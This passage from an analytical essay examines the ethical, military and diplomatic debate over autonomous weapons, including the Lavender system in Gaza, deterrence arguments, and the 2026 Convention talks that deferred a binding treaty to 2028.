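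Sharkey has long replied that robots cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, so people must keep control of attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) made a similar argument, using the example of a frightened civilian who might look like a threatening fighter. A soldier has to understand the person's intentions to tell the difference, and the organisation thought a robot could not do this. AI has improved a lot since then, so it would be unwise to base a permanent ban on what machines can't do. But identifying a tank is still much easier than working out what a frightened person intends.

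Garcia's objection based on dignity would stand even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians. Arkin's best reply is that upholding this principle might lead to more civilian deaths. If a machine made fewer mistakes, a government that banned it would have to explain to the families of civilians killed by soldiers why human judgment was worth the extra deaths. Garcia's argument about the threshold for war is a second answer, because a weapon that kills fewer civilians in each attack could still kill more in total if governments attacked more often.

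Evidence from recent wars is hard to apply to this dispute. By early 2026, armies had used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf, but many of these systems left the choice of target to a person. In Ukraine, for example, a pilot may choose a target and let software guide the drone through the last part of its flight if jamming cuts the radio link. The drone finishes the attack on its own, but it is not an autonomous weapon by Garcia's definition. Such drones show why armies want more autonomy, but they provide little evidence of how well machines would choose targets.

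Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, was not an autonomous weapon either, because it recommended people as targets and human operators authorised the strikes. In the first phase of the war that began in October 2023, it generated tens of thousands of potential targets, according to the Lieber Institute. Operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. The Israeli army has disputed press accounts of how it used the system.

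If the reports are accurate, Lavender is good evidence that human approval can become a formality. This is a problem for the American position, which relies on the judgment of commanders and operators. It is also a problem for Garcia, because a treaty that only required someone to approve each attack would have allowed the same practice, although her own conditions for meaningful human control are stricter.

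But Lavender is not evidence that a machine acting alone would have killed more civilians, or fewer. Much of the harm depended on the rules people set. The army reportedly accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking Hamas member, and a perfectly accurate weapon following the same rule would still have killed many civilians.

Ireland told the September meeting that armies were increasingly using autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and New Zealand also said their use was accelerating. Neither country's statement described a strike in which a machine had chosen the target. To test Arkin's claim, investigators would need to compare civilian deaths in similar attacks by soldiers and by autonomous weapons, under the same rules on acceptable harm. They would also need to know whether armies launched more attacks once they had the machines.

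Such a comparison requires records of what each weapon detected and why it fired. Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted that the Group had dropped wording on traceability from its final report, which would have helped investigators obtain those records. Governments that expect autonomous weapons to save civilians have a good reason to want that wording restored.

### Do the weapons destabilise relations or deter attack?

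The counterargument to Garcia's security argument is that autonomous weapons could prevent wars by deterring attacks. A small country might defend itself with large numbers of cheap machines that keep working when an invader jams their communications. If the invader expects heavy losses, it may decide not to attack.

According to the Lieber Institute, the United States also argues that fixed standards of control could put its forces at a disadvantage against adversaries who ignore them. A ship that had to wait for an operator might lose the few seconds it has to stop incoming missiles. India's point that security conditions differ is also somewhat persuasive, since a country with a hostile neighbour has more to lose from giving up a useful weapon.

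Garcia's best-developed answer is her comparison with the Cold War arms race. Supporters of deterrence can claim that period as a success, but nuclear deterrence depended on leaders having time to think and being able to tell who had attacked them. Autonomous weapons could reduce both. A machine might respond to a false alarm within seconds, and the other side might mistake this for a deliberate attack. India has itself warned of escalation, so a government can share some of Garcia's fears and still be wary of a treaty.

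The deterrence argument is also weaker against the treaty that many supporters now want. According to Edwards, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called in November 2026 for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. Many defences against missiles, drones and ships could remain legal under such a treaty. It would still put a country at some military disadvantage if it wanted autonomous weapons to stop enemy infantry. The deterrence argument is stronger against a ban that includes defensive weapons, and Garcia's own position on those has varied.

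The spread of AI-assisted weapons to several wars fits her prediction about proliferation, but it doesn't show that autonomy caused any of those wars or prevented others. Successful deterrence is particularly hard to prove, because a government that decides not to attack rarely explains why.

Better evidence would come from confrontations between states that both have autonomous weapons. If one side's weapons fired without a specific order and the other retaliated before leaders could intervene, Garcia's fears would look justified. Records showing that a government had called off an attack because of its opponent's autonomous defences would support the case for deterrence, especially if those defences had caused no false alarms.

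## Whether the Convention can produce a treaty

The Convention could still produce a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but probably not by 2028. At the Review Conference in November 2026, its parties gave the Group two more years to write an "instrument" but put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The United States and Russia oppose binding rules, and either country can block them. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the Convention without those two countries, as governments did to ban landmines and cluster munitions.

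### From discussion to drafting

The parties have slowly widened the mandate for these talks. The 2013 mandate allowed only discussion, and the Group that replaced the informal meetings after 2016 had no instruction to write a treaty. Its main early result was the guiding principles of 2019.

Many governments wanted to open treaty negotiations at the December 2021 Review Conference. Russia, India and the United States were among those that opposed this. The parties instead told the Group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to United Nations (2022). The Group could discuss a new protocol under this mandate but did not have to write one.

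In November 2023 the parties gave the Group the more specific task of formulating, by 2026, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The elements were parts of a possible text, such as a definition and a list of duties, and the instrument could be anything from a treaty to a code of conduct. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing published by the Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft without first settling their main disagreement.

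That draft was the rolling text, which in den Bosch introduced in 2024 and kept revising. The United Kingdom (2025) credited it with much of the Group's progress, because delegations had to engage with actual wording. But the December 2025 version still noted that no part had reached consensus until the whole text had, so any government could reopen a paragraph until then.

The Group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the UN documents, describes the elements. They exclude weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and timing. Under them, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human command, limit the kinds of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible.

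These elements would give negotiators a good start on the regulations in a two-tier treaty, but the prohibitions are mostly missing. The ICRC complained that the Group had only restated general principles of humanitarian law, and that the elements no longer included a ban on unpredictable weapons despite broad support for one.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. Governments came to the conference divided over whether to negotiate one. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the Group to negotiate a protocol within a year. The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding instrument, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification.

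Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, offered a compromise on timing. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), his draft mandate of 23 October provided for negotiations on a protocol, with a draft ready by 2028. The conference kept that deadline but almost nothing else from his draft mandate.

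| Mandate | What the Group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states' proposal | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| American proposal | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

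Before the conference, diplomats had expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the Convention was working.

Most of what is publicly known about the last night comes from Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for new international law. A clear majority supported Schialer's protocol early in the week. By Thursday evening the main parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed on. On Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions.

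At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and the parties agreed that the Group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, confirmed to AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

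The rest of the mandate leaves the nature of the instrument open. According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The Group will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, the Group must recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

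The words "elaborate" and "instrument" both allow for a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted a binding one. The Convention's parties agreed in 2002 to negotiate an "instrument" on explosives left behind after wars, and this became Protocol V a year later. But the cybercrime committee knew it was writing a convention, while governments in the Group can spend the two years arguing about what kind of instrument they are writing.

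Thöni expected the Group to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. That reading is generous, because the parties had just removed "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). It is a step forward from 2023, since the Group will now write the instrument itself and has to address whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called the mandate a significant achievement but admitted that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

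### What the consensus rule does

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the level of support halfway through the conference. The Convention has 128 parties, so the 98 states would make up 77 per cent of the membership if all of them were parties. But states outside the Convention can attend as observers, and no published breakdown found so far shows how many of the 98 are parties. Supporters would still be a majority of the membership if no more than 33 of the 98 were non-parties.

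Campaigners also cite the vote of 29 October 2026 in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The committee called on the Convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. All of these except North Korea are parties to the Convention, so at most 123 parties can have voted in favour. At least 40 of the 163 therefore have no say in the Convention's decisions. The resolution also left open whether the instrument should be binding, so the vote is weaker evidence of support for a treaty than the smaller figure of 98.

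Either number would probably have been enough to start negotiations under majority voting, but under consensus one objection was enough to stop them. Consensus also means that governments that want a result have to keep making concessions, while those content with no result can wait. The majority gave way several times on the last night, while Russia's delegates reportedly said only that they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any kind of negotiations.

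Procedural objections can also use up the time. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, because they had agreed on a shortened format without a general debate.

The Convention has not produced a protocol since 2003. In 2006 its parties gave up on one about anti-vehicle mines after "five years of intensive work", as Austria's delegate described it, according to the United Nations record of that year's Review Conference. Requiring consensus can also help governments that want strong rules. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions and allowed others. Dozens of governments that had already accepted a full ban refused to agree to it, and it failed.

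Opponents of a treaty will have two chances to block it in 2028. The Group must adopt its recommendation by consensus, and the parties, which by custom also decide by consensus, must then agree to act on it. A binding protocol would need the United States and Russia to change their positions or at least let others go ahead. Such a protocol would not bind them unless they accepted it, since parties need not accept every protocol. Only 111 of the 128 had accepted the one on blinding lasers by May 2026. The two countries' resistance suggests that they expect a protocol to put pressure on them even if they never join.

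### Geneva or another forum

The case for staying in Geneva is that the governments most likely to build autonomous weapons take part there. The European Union (2025) called the Convention "the relevant international forum" but expected concrete results by the end of 2026. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules would work only if all relevant states took part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 argued that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

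This argument is strongest if the talks can produce rules that those governments will accept. They might well accept non-binding guidelines. The United States has already proposed some, and its officers might take rules that it helped to write more seriously than a treaty it had rejected. The argument is weak for a binding ban on weapons that target people, because taking part in the talks has not brought the United States or Russia any closer to accepting one.

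The General Assembly is the most obvious alternative, because it decides by vote and includes every UN member, about a third of which are outside the Convention. The New York consultations it ordered for May 2025 only supplemented the Geneva talks and had no mandate to negotiate. The Assembly could go further by passing a new resolution to convene a treaty conference that decides by majority, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2016.

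Support in the Assembly is broad but would probably shrink if a resolution proposed moving the talks out of Geneva. Some of the 163 governments that voted for the October resolution may have done so because it kept the talks there by asking the Convention's parties to negotiate. Opposition among the military powers has also grown. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution, but by October 2026 the United States and Israel had joined them.

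The Assembly can also adopt a text that failed to win consensus elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. If the Group completes a good draft by 2028 and one or two governments block it, supporters could take that draft to the Assembly too. This is a reason to keep working in Geneva for now, provided the draft does not become too weak to be worth adopting.

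A group of governments could also hold its own conference outside the UN. In 1996 the Convention's parties tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban the mines. That October, Canada invited other governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 did so in December 1997. Norway began similar talks on cluster munitions in early 2007, after the Convention's parties failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Governments adopted a treaty banning them in May 2008.

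Both processes were fast because they admitted only governments that accepted the aim, and because one government was willing to lead. The seven states behind the one-year proposal are natural candidates to lead a process on autonomous weapons. Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the Convention. But the earlier campaigns could show governments thousands of people whom the weapons had maimed, and they sought bans on familiar weapons. Autonomous weapons have few confirmed victims so far, and governments still disagree about which of these weapons to prohibit.

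### Would a treaty without the main powers change their conduct?

The United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty, so their behaviour since then is the best available evidence of how such treaties affect states that stay out. For the United States, the evidence is mixed. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. For years American forces hardly used either weapon. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. The treaties probably made these weapons more politically damaging to use or supply, but the US government accepted that damage once it thought the military need was great enough.

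Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and there is little sign that the treaties banning them restrained it. Its conduct also led five countries on its border, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, to leave the landmine treaty, and Lithuania has left the cluster munition treaty too. Members of a treaty banning autonomous weapons would face the same pressure to leave if they believed that an enemy was gaining an advantage by using them.

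The Arms Trade Treaty is a slightly more hopeful precedent. China abstained when the Assembly adopted it in 2013 but joined in 2020. Russia has never joined, and the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. A major power can therefore join a treaty that began without it, although export limits affect an army less than giving up a weapon does.

Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons. Investigators can identify a landmine or an unexploded bomblet from its remains, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered. A government could therefore use autonomous weapons and deny it, and critics would find it hard to disprove the denial without the weapon's internal records.

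A treaty without the main powers would still bind its members, many of which buy weapons or host companies that make parts for them. It could reduce the market for autonomous weapons that target people and make it awkward for allies to use them together. The effect on allies might be small, since the cluster munition treaty lets its members fight alongside states that use those weapons. Judging by earlier treaties, a separate ban would probably have some influence on American purchases and exports in peacetime, and very little on Russia in a war.

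### Garcia on the stalemate

Garcia called for a treaty outside the Convention in December 2017, only a month after the Group's first session, when there was little evidence of how the Group would perform. The failures of 2021 and 2026 have since made her objection to consensus look well founded, but they don't show that another forum would have produced an effective treaty.

Her proposal is also hard to reconcile with her hopes for American leadership, because a majority vote can produce a treaty without the United States but can't make the United States lead or join. Her work on norms suggests that a treaty can still change what governments expect of one another, including those that stay out. The American record on cluster munitions gives this some support, but the Russian record gives it almost none.

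In September 2024 Garcia was still blaming the delay on myths that diplomats repeated in Geneva. Misunderstandings may have slowed the talks, but they don't explain the American and Russian opposition in 2026. Garcia has made no known public comment on the November outcome, so it is unclear whether she would now wait for the Group's report in 2028 or press governments to leave at once.
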